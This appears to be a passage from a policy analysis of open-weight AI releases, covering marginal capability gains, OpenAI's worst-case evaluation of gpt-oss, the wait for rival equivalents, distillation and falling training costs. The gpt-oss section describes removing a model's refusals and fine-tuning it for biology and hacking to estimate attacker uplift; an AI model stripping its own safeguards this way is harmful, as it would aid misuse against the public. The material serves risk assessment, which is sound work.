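where $c_a(m)$ is the new model's score on that ability. If the user can't afford to run it, the step is zero.

Suppose one existing open model scores 70 in biology and 40 in hacking, and another scores 50 and 60. Both average 55. A new model that scores 65 and 68 averages 66.5, which is 11.5 points higher. But users could already choose the better of the two older models for each field, so the new one adds nothing in biology and 8 points in hacking. If the new model instead scored 30 in biology and 75 in hacking, its average would be only 52.5, lower than either older model's, but it would raise the best hacking score available from an open model by 15 points.

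Switching between models does not help when one task needs both abilities at once, so the test should cover the whole task. Testing too many abilities is also risky, because a model that is only as good as its rivals will come first on some of them by chance. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests concentrating on bottleneck capabilities, the ones that most directly decide whether someone can cause a particular harm. Measuring what Kimi K3 added to GLM-5.2 in hacking, for example, requires hacking tests chosen beforehand.

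How far a release advances what someone can obtain also depends on the hardware they can afford. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller model runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. It answered 71.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 80.1% for the larger model, and fixed 60.7% of a set of real software faults, against 62.4%. Because the stronger model was released the same day, the smaller one was unlikely to set a record among all open models. But someone with a 16-gigabyte laptop can't use the larger model, so for them the advance is the smaller model's lead over other models that fit on that laptop.

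Lower running costs can have the same effect. Willison describes a chart on which DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scores 50 on the Intelligence Index at about 2.8 cents per task. GLM-5.2 already had 51 in Bulatov's June data, so the new model probably didn't set a record. But models with similar scores cost about ten times as much to use. Until its release, someone who could spend only five cents per task had to use a weaker model. These prices are for hosted use and only roughly indicate the cost of running a model oneself.

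### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with existing models before publishing its weights on 5 August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) retrained the model to see how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Developers of open models had usually reported only how often the released version refused dangerous requests.

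They imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, access to specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused requests. They then trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser and specialist material. They trained another to be as good as possible at hacking, using 264 challenges from security competitions.

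The study compared the results with those of other models and with the "High" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High, and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four further tests.

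| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Clearly above all three |
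| Average of SecureBio's four tests | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |

The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. On the professional-level challenges, the hacking version scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its lead over the original gpt-oss-120b was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time and tools poorly, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible when searching public code for flaws, but would probably give an attacker away on a live system.

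OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, but did not substantially advance it. This conclusion is stronger than it looks because the team retrained only its own model and tested the open rivals largely as released. It therefore probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those rivals and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

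The conclusion also depended on timing. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main open comparison and added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the study. Qwen3 Thinking came out only eleven days before gpt-oss. SecureBio had finished its tests by then, so the lead of 3 to 5 points it found is over the older DeepSeek model alone.

### What the outside reviewers could check

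OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. For example, it added training material on faulty lab procedures and built a new test from procedures that are not online.

In its review, METR (2025) could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and it did not judge whether the company should release the weights. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR judged that OpenAI fully addressed five of its six urgent recommendations. The sixth was to state clearly what results would put a model at High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how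 close either model came to the threshold for High.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI measured its model against a baseline that keeps changing, under its own rules and without external oversight. The oversight objection is slightly too strong, because outsiders improved the tests, although they had no say in the decision.

### Whether later releases repeated the test

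Özcan and colleagues added that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

At least one later developer, Thinking Machines, did something similar. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company assessed Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models from 2026. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, and the company also made versions of both models that complied with harmful requests. It found that these versions gave no new help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and were comparable to existing open models.

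Thinking Machines ran a narrower test than OpenAI. It reports removing refusals but does not report any extra training in biology or hacking, and it gives neither scores nor the names of the comparison models. Removing refusals shows what a model already knows, while training it further in a field gives some idea of what a well-funded attacker could add. In OpenAI's study, the further training made only a small difference for hacking, but that may not hold for later models.

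As another precaution, Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, according to the framework it wrote with Concordia AI.

### "No worse than what is already out"

This defence of a release holds only if the older open model is equally capable when the same user uses it for the same purpose after the same amount of retraining.

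OpenAI's study satisfies these conditions better for a well-funded attacker than for an ordinary one. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Qwen3-235B-Thinking has twice as many weights and would need about 125 gigabytes even with the same degree of compression. A person with one such chip could run gpt-oss at full speed but not Qwen3-235B-Thinking, so the release may have added more to that person's capabilities than the study's comparison implies. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only scores, and that models may also differ in how easy they are to run or retrain.

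Comparing gpt-oss with o3 helps to show how dangerous gpt-oss could be. It does not show that the release left the AI capability anyone can obtain unchanged, because o3 is a closed model that OpenAI can withdraw.

### Many small steps

Even if each release is compared fairly with the best open model, a series of small advances can add up to a large one, because each new model raises the baseline for the next. Suppose every lab publishes a model only if it scores at most three points above the best open one on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Ten successive releases that each gain two points would all pass, and together they would raise the best open score by 20 points, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In general, a rule that allows a step of up to $\delta$ lets the best open score rise by up to $n\delta$ after $n$ releases, and it doesn't limit $n$.

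Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could bring open models to a High level without any clear jump. Concordia AI and Z.AI likewise say in their framework that small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable.

One reply is that a developer controls only its own model. If a rival would have published an equivalent three weeks later, withholding the model delays the increase in open capability by three weeks, however large that increase is. This holds for a single lab, but not for a government or a group of labs acting together. In the last full week of April 2026, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and DeepSeek each published a model within two points of the other two. Each could have truthfully said that its own release hardly mattered, but if all three had withheld their models, the best open model would have been less capable until someone else caught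 up.

Another reply is that defences improve too. Thinking Machines notes that defenders already face open models at least as strong as Inkling in dangerous fields. Small advances give defenders more chances to adapt than one large jump would, but this helps only if they adapt as fast as the models improve.

A better safeguard is to use a fixed limit as well as the comparison. OpenAI did this in principle by testing gpt-oss against its High level, and Wallace and colleagues recommend that other developers also consider absolute risk. The limit has to be public and set in advance. Otherwise, the developer can move it along with the baseline, which is why METR's unanswered question matters. Developers could also compare each new model with the open models of a year earlier, so that they notice when many small steps add up to a large one.

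A fixed limit still binds only the labs that accept it. Once another lab publishes a model beyond the limit, a careful developer can no longer keep that level of capability from the public by withholding its own equivalent.

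## When another lab would have released an equivalent

If a developer withholds a model, the public waits only until another developer openly releases one as good. A first estimate of that wait, based on past releases, is the number of days from each leading open release to the next open model from a different developer that scored at least as high.

Later models from the same developer don't count. If Moonshot AI had kept Kimi K3 private, it probably would not have released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more training. The release date of K3.1 Pro is therefore weak evidence of how long people would have waited for a substitute for K3.

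### The leaders of 2026

The table uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Scores from versions 4 and 5 are not comparable. The waits are calculated from the dates, and Artificial Analysis does not publish them.

| Open release | Weights public (2026) | Score, version 4 | Score, version 5 | First open model from another lab at least as good | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | 16 June | 51, later 53 | – | Kimi K3 | 41 days |
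| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 27 July | 57, later 59 | – | GLM-5.3 | At least 22 days |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 12 August | 58 | – | Kimi K3, already out | None |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | After 18 August | 60 | 32 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Less than 78 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 4 November | – | 46 | None by 5 December | 31 days so far |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December | – | – | Kimi K3.1 Pro, already out | None |

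CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, gives 16 June as GLM-5.2's release date. Based on its own tests, it judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Moonshot AI launched K3 on 16 July, but Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the weights would follow only on 27 July, 41 days after GLM-5.2's release. Counting to K3's launch instead would cut the gap to 30 days.

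Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives K3 57 points. Scores within version 4 then rose slightly. By mid-August, GLM-5.2 had 53 points, according to Willison, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives Alibaba's model 58. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8* puts K3 one point above that. The models stayed in the same order, so the waits are unchanged. Ergo's row is based on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, where Ergo scores below K3.1 Pro.

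Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 18 August with 60 points but held back the weights for safety testing, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Each day of that delay lengthens K3's wait and shortens GLM-5.3's. If GLM-5.3's weights came out before K3.1 Pro's, the two waits add up to 100 days, whatever the exact release date.

This makes it possible to estimate an average. The waits run end to end from 16 June to 5 December, which is 172 days, and in that time the lead passed to another lab three times. If equivalents arrive at a constant rate, the best estimate of the rate is the number of arrivals divided by all the time spent waiting, including the wait that is still running:

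$$\hat r=\frac{3}{172\ \text{days}}\approx 6.4\ \text{a year},\qquad \frac{1}{\hat r}\approx 57\ \text{days}.$$

Nobody has matched K3.1 Pro yet, but leaving it out would give a wait of 47 days, which is too short because long waits are the most likely to be unfinished at the time of the count.

Three arrivals are too few to estimate the average wait precisely. Even if the assumption of a constant rate were exactly right, a 90% interval for that average would run from about 22 to 210 days. Releases from earlier in the year are consistent with that range. Z.AI's GLM-5 took the open lead on 11 February, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) shows Moonshot AI's model taking it 68 days later. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied with K2.6 within about a week after that.

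### How close is close enough

Qwen3.8-Max scored one point less than K3. Anyone who would accept that difference waited 16 days for a substitute, instead of at least 22.

The threshold matters more for K3.1 Pro because no other lab has matched its general score, but a user may need a less capable model. Raschka puts Ergo at the level of Claude Fable 5, so if Moonshot AI had kept K3.1 Pro private, someone who needed an open model of that class would have waited 27 days for Ergo.

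Whether Ergo could substitute for K3.1 Pro also depends on the type of work. Coding and science each make up a quarter of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and Ergo is much better at coding. In results that Amazon (2026) published with the weights, Ergo scored 74.2% on one software test against 77.9% for K3.1 Pro, but only 21.3% against 35.7% on a test of scientific computing. On a private set of tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo beat K3.1 Pro by 65.4 to 58.6. Amazon kept those tasks out of training, though a company's own tasks may still suit its own model. Ergo was probably an adequate substitute for much software work, but it was not one for scientific computing.

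The comparison also depends on what hardware people can afford. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, far too many for a home computer. Willison reports that by 17 August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, with 27 billion weights, was one point behind it. Within about two months of GLM-5.2's release, people who could never run it could run a model that scored almost as high.

### What later models take from earlier ones

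The observed wait equals the advance only if the rival lab would have published on the same day anyway. Let $W_i$ be the observed wait for rival $i$, let $s_i$ be the number of days by which the release sped that rival up, and let $h_i$ be the number of days by which the release made it hold back. Without the release, the wait for an open equivalent would have been

$$T=\min_i\,(W_i+s_i-h_i).$$

Labs do reuse each other's work. Z.AI built DeepSeek Sparse Attention into GLM-5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Attention is the part of a model that relates each word to the words before it, and DeepSeek's version, from its V3 family, saves computation by looking only at the words likely to matter. Z.AI also made GLM-5 larger, at 744 billion weights, which brought it closer to the 671 billion of the V3 models. The shared attention mechanism is much better evidence of copying than the similar size,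 since labs with similar budgets may settle on similar sizes independently.

Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that many Chinese labs routinely build on their peers' innovations and that good ideas spread quickly. He adds that researchers in both countries once experimented on Meta's Llama models, and that the results influenced later models from other developers. Alibaba's Qwen models now have that role.

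For a single release, though, $s_i$ includes only what the rival took from that release. If Z.AI had withheld GLM-5, DeepSeek's attention mechanism would still have been public, and the next lab could have used it. What a rival took from older releases matters for the counterfactual in which every lab stops publishing, because even labs training private models would then move more slowly.

Timing limits how much a rival can have borrowed from a release, since pre-training alone takes weeks or months. Xiaomi published MiMo V2.5 Pro too soon after K2.6 to have learned much from it. Moonshot AI had 30 days between Z.AI's publication of GLM-5.2 and its own launch of K3, probably too little time to change the design of a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot could still have tried out a post-training idea or trained K3 on some of GLM-5.2's answers, so an $s_i$ of a few days seems plausible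 in that case, but not one of several months.

Other rivals also limit the effect. If K3 would have arrived a full month later without GLM-5.2, the wait would have grown only from 41 days to 57, because Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max 57 days after GLM-5.2. This assumes that GLM-5.2 did not speed up Alibaba too.

Borrowing is hardest to correct for when the follower starts from the released weights or copies the published method, as the teams that reproduced DeepSeek-R1 did. Z.AI made GLM-5.3 purely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and another lab with enough hardware could have tried the same. The date of that lab's model would be almost no evidence of when it would have built a comparable one without GLM-5.2. An estimator would have to ask what the lab could have made by applying the same training to the best older open model.

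### Learning from closed models

Lambert thinks constant distillation from the strongest closed models probably explains much of how open developers keep up. He expects distillation to matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning, because a model then improves mainly through its own attempts at tasks and less by imitating another model.

Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese labs of distilling their models. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has also accused Moonshot AI of using Fable's best outputs to train K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article includes no reply from Moonshot. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its developer, Z.AI, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source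 model accelerates AI hacking threat*.

The public evidence that Moonshot AI trained K3 on Claude's answers is circumstantial. K3 comes close to the leading American models on general tests, but in a joint British and American evaluation it scored 32.2% at exploiting software flaws, against 76.2% for the leading American models. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain few good examples of hacking. K3's weakness is what one would expect if Moonshot AI had trained it on such answers, or if the company had simply done little training on hacking. The closed labs hold records of who sent which requests, which would be stronger evidence.

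By Raschka's count, Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot AI launched K3. That is long enough to collect answers and fine-tune on them, but not to pre-train a model of K3's size. Raschka also puts K3's lag at 95 days, so some closed model had reached K3's level by about 23 April, well before anyone outside Anthropic could use Fable 5. If the accusation is true, Fable probably improved K3 late in its training and was not the source of most of its ability. Earlier closed models could have contributed more.

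A rival that trains mainly by distilling closed models loses little when an open developer withholds a release, because those models are still available. In that case $s_i$ is small and the observed wait is a fairly good estimate of the advance.

An average release rate hides how unevenly equivalents arrive. Several rivals may depend on the same teacher models, so their releases are not independent. After a strong new closed model comes out, several labs can start work at once, and their equivalents may then appear close together, as three open models did in April 2026. People waited about a week for an equal to K2.6, the first of the three. The last had no close successor, and Z.AI did not publish GLM-5.2 until 57 days after K2.6.

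Labs that distill from the same closed models can also all lose access to them at once. Suppose three labs each release an equivalent twice a year, but would manage only one a year without access to closed models. If the closed labs found a way to block distillation, the expected wait would double from two months to four. Having three labs protects against the failure of any one of them, but not against this shared loss. Estimates for a capability level that no closed model has reached should leave out distillation, because there is no model at that level to distill from.

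### When one lab sets most of the records

Moonshot AI and Z.AI have alternated in the lead for most of the past year. Moonshot AI led with Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and later with K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro. Z.AI led with GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and, by about a point, GLM-5.3.

An average wait that depends so heavily on one lab is fragile. If a lab supplies a share $q$ of the equivalents and then stops publishing, the total rate falls from $r$ to $(1-q)r$, and the expected wait becomes

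$$\frac{1}{(1-q)\,r}.$$

Moonshot AI released two of the three equivalents in the table, so $q$ is two thirds and the wait would triple, from 57 days to 172.

That is too pessimistic, because the formula leaves out the runners-up. A better check is to remove Moonshot AI's models from the record and count again. Qwen3.8-Max then becomes the first match for GLM-5.2, after 57 days instead of 41. GLM-5.3 comes next, and then Ergo on 1 December. Ergo beats GLM-5.3 on every test where Amazon's announcement shows both. The lead still changes three times in 172 days, so the average wait is still 57 days.

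Without Moonshot AI, however, the models would have been worse. The best open model in early December would probably have been Ergo, which scored 14 points below K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index. The best open model can be replaced just as often when scores are lower, so the recount should also keep the original threshold. With Moonshot AI removed, no open model reaches K3.1 Pro's level.

I would give the results with and without the dominant lab, and say which one suits the decision. Moonshot AI's rivals can use the result that includes it, because its next model is a possible substitute for their own. The result without Moonshot AI suits the lab itself, or a government considering a rule that would bind it. That result assumes that the other labs would have released the same models on the same dates, which becomes less believable the more they learn from Moonshot AI.

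Being in the same country creates a similar dependence between labs. A policy change in Beijing could affect Moonshot AI, Z.AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi together, which an analysis that removes one lab at a time would miss. When Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June, it became the strongest American open model, with a score of 47.7, about six points behind K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026).

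### What could lengthen the wait

Several companies could release an equivalent open model whenever they liked. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 was three points above K3 in July 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was two points above. Neither company published its model's weights. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave Chinese dominate open frontier models* attributes this to incentives more than ability, since American labs make their money from paid access.

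Open developers are also tempted to keep their models closed once the models are good enough to sell. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August but kept a September update closed. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives that update 34 points on version 5, two more than GLM-5.3. If Alibaba had published it, people would have had a second open model of GLM-5.3's class within weeks of GLM-5.3's launch. Alibaba also kept its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed. A lab's past open releases are therefore not enough reason to assume it will publish substitutes in the future.

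The number of serious contenders may also shrink. Lambert argues that only the most successful open models find many users, and expects this to push small and medium-sized developers towards specialised models or other businesses. A specialised model can still replace a general one for particular tasks, but not for the full range.

Limits on access to chips could also lengthen the wait. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, but the United States now restricts this. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to double if it loses this access completely. If the gap doubled only for Moonshot AI, the average wait would rise from 57 days to 86, and if it doubled for every lab in the table, the average would rise to 115. These figures are rough, and the slowdown might be uneven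 because an upgrade like K3.1 Pro usually needs less computation than a new model.

China's draft export controls, which AsiaOne described in October, cover some AI models but exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases, including published weights. The exemption may encourage labs to publish, but a new model is not public until its release, so officials might still be able to delay it.

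Labs' announced plans can give a narrower estimate of when an equivalent would have been released than averages can. According to Axios, Z.AI's founder Jie Tang said in June that the company would probably have an open model to rival Fable before the end of the year. Someone estimating K3.1 Pro's advance on 4 November could have expected from this forecast that a substitute at Fable 5's level would arrive within 57 days. Amazon, which the forecast did not cover, released one after 27 days.

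## How falling training costs put the same capability within reach

People who cannot get a capability from an open release can try to train a model that has it, without waiting for another lab to publish weights. They mainly need money, and the amount needed falls every year.

### Cheaper training helps everyone at once

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of how this works. An actor spends $i$ dollars on training. Hardware prices determine how many calculations that money buys, $f_h(i)$, and training methods determine how good a model those calculations produce. The model's performance is then

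$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big),$$

where $f_a$ stands for the quality of the methods. Both functions improve over time. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, and algorithmic efficiency rises as researchers find ways to reach the same performance with fewer calculations.

These improvements make it cheaper to train a model to a given level of performance, so more actors can afford to do it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The improvements also let a developer train a better model on the same budget, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect.

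Suppose a large company spends $100 million on training, a smaller one $1 million and a hobbyist $1,000, and a model can do some useful task once it reaches a certain level of performance. The large company reaches that level first. Some years later, training a model to the same level costs $1 million, so the smaller company can do it too. Eventually the hobbyist can also afford it. By then the large company, still spending $100 million, has a far better model, probably with new capabilities that the other two lack.

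This analysis assumes that everyone has the same methods and pays the same prices, so more money always buys a better model and the largest spender stays ahead, even as progress improves everyone's results. The gap can close when performance nears a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the biggest spenders almost nothing to gain and let others catch up.

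Leaders' budgets also change. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Only part of that pays for training. But if a leader's training budget grew fourfold a year while the cost of a given capability fell sixfold, an actor with a constant budget would take about nine months longer to reach each year's new capabilities than to reach the previous year's.

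### How long a smaller budget has to wait

Let $C$ be what a capability cost when someone first reached it, and let $g$ be the factor by which that cost falls each year. After $t$ years the cost is $C/g^t$. An actor with budget $B$ can afford it once this equals $B$, which gives a wait of

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln g}.$$

If the capability first cost $100 million and the actor has $1 million, the cost has to fall a hundredfold. That takes about 4.2 years at $g = 3$ and 2.6 years at $g = 6$. An actor with $10 million waits half as long, because a hundredfold fall is two tenfold falls in a row.

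Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. The cost fell at least 200-fold in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year. The separate trends they cite predict a similar fall of about 160-fold. Over four years, chips that double in performance per dollar every two years would cut the cost fourfold, and methods that halve the necessary calculations every nine months would cut it about 40-fold. For language models, they mention a company's claim, two years after GPT-3, to match its quality for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

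The formula uses how much the price of training falls each year, but most published estimates cover only the fall in the number of calculations needed. If better methods alone cut the calculations 6-fold a year ($g = 6$) and chips keep improving at the same pace, the price falls about 8.5-fold a year and the wait shortens from 2.6 years to 2.2. If methods cut the calculations 3-fold a year ($g = 3$), the wait shortens from 4.2 years to 3.2.

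The formula measures the wait from the day somebody first reached the capability, but the advance starts at the open release, so an estimator has to subtract the time between the two dates. With a lag of 64 days, like Kimi K3.1 Pro's, a wait of 2.6 years leaves an advance of about 2.4 years by this route.

Even so, waiting for training costs to fall is slow compared with waiting for another lab to release an equivalent model. Equivalents of the leading open models of 2026 arrived after 57 days on average, about a sixteenth of the 2.6 years. As long as several labs keep publishing, the option to train a model for $1 million therefore hardly affects how much sooner a single release gives an actor with that budget the capability.

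At $g = 6$, an actor would need about $76 million ($100 million divided by $6^{57/365}$) to train an equivalent within 57 days. Anyone who can spend that much on one training run is close to being a rival lab. For everyone else, training their own model matters mainly if all labs stop publishing, in which case the advance can be several years instead of two months.

### Estimates of the yearly fall

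Researchers usually call the fall in the number of calculations needed to train a model to a given capability "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls that name a bit of a misnomer, because better training data also contributes.

The best-known historical estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year. This estimate covers only pre-training, so it excludes gains from better fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

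*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives about sixfold a year, using capability scores on the scale behind Epoch AI's index. The difficulty is to separate better methods from bigger budgets, since both grew together. The study assumes that a model's capability $c$ depends on its training computation $F$ as

$$c = k\ln F + b,$$

where $k$ is the gain from more computation and $b$ is the quality of the methods. To find $k$, it compares models of different sizes that Meta trained in the same way. Three generations of Llama, with four models each, give an average of 0.168. With $k$ known, one can work out $b$ for every other model. Among the best models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, and since a higher $b$ means that a smaller $F$ is enough, the necessary computation fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ each year.

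The result depends heavily on those twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly fall and the Llama 3.1 family about twentyfold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no fall to 50-fold. An appendix describes a more direct method, based on finding later models that matched an earlier one with less computation. It gives a median of about tenfold, with results from twofold to 400-fold.

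Scher (2025) argues in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that this direct method is the better one for estimating how fast others can catch up. Scher divided the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index into levels five points apart. For each level, Scher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less computation than any before them. The computation needed to reach a level fell by a median of 16-fold a year across levels, and by 57-fold in an average that gives more weight to the levels with better data.

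Catching up may well be faster than advancing the frontier. The follower knows the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the outputs of existing models. The sixfold estimate excludes models known to be distilled, while Scher includes them. Including them makes sense for someone who wants to reproduce a capability by any available means, but less sense for a future in which labs have cut off access to the models that followers learn from.

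The high figures also have weaknesses. At one level, Scher's line falls 30,000-fold a year. The first model to reach that level was xAI's Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with a much lower estimated computation. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used a lot of computation for its level, not because training methods improved that much in a week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had produced the whole result, but withdrew the objection after Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold. A harder objection to answer is that newer models often reason at length before they answer, so they need less computation in training partly because they use more each time someone runs them. Later developers may also have trained their models harder for the tests in the index.

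Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The commenter thought the method unreliable but still forecast about a 13-fold fall over the following year for one score, partly because they expected the index to exaggerate progress. That forecast was for September 2026, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, so it cannot be checked against current scores.

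The table shows the wait for an actor with $1 million when the capability first cost $100 million. It leaves out cheaper chips.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 2.6 years (1.2 years to never) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct method | 10-fold (2 to 400) | 2.0 years (0.8 to 6.6) |
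| Scher, median level | 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| Scher, overall view | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 1.5 years (0.9 to 6.6) |
| Scher, weighted average | 57-fold | 1.1 years |

Even at 57-fold the wait is about seven times as long as the 57 days for another lab's release.

### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026 Anthropic published its record of pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most Claude models released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that set new records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress.

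A limit on operations affects how far to trust the other estimates, though it does not give a value for $g$. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If outsiders have also overestimated the computation behind other recent models, those models' methods are better than the sixfold estimate assumes, and the true fall is faster. Scher's figures could be wrong in the other direction, because overestimating the computation of the first model to reach a level makes the later fall look steeper than it was.

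The disclosure also suggests that measures based only on pre-training leave out considerable gains in capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which the threefold estimate does not cover.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reads the figure as bad news for treaties that would monitor only large computing clusters, because smaller ones might soon be enough. A reply points out that Anthropic said "most" models, so its strongest may have used more. There is another reason for caution: McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. Someone without its methods would need more computation to get the same result.

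### Savings that depend on scale

The formula uses one value of $g$ for every model, large or small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether this is reasonable by removing well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computation, and together they reduced it less than tenfold, far below the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

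They found most of the missing savings in changes that save more as models grow. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Their Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a better one. They extended this trend to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, and added the effect of a later correction in how developers balance a model's size against the amount of training text. They estimate total savings of about 3,360-fold at that scale, but perhaps only 20-fold for models trained with $10^{16}$ operations, about a million times less computation. The switch to the Transformer and the later correction make up 88% of the larger figure on a logarithmic scale.

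The large figure is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights, and it is sensitive to how well the LSTMs performed. The experiments also leave out improvements in data, and the study stops at 2023. But other evidence points the same way. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used less than a tenth as many chip hours as Llama 3.1 405B's, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* says that DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations work best at scale.

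Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from new methods than those with small budgets. This is clearest for the performance effect, where a university group that can afford only small models gains much less from the same discovery than a company that trains large ones.

The access effect is different because the saving depends on how capable the target model is. If a capability once needed a huge LSTM, a small actor who builds a Transformer to match it gets the large saving, even on a modest budget. So scale-dependence alone does not keep a small actor from an old capability.

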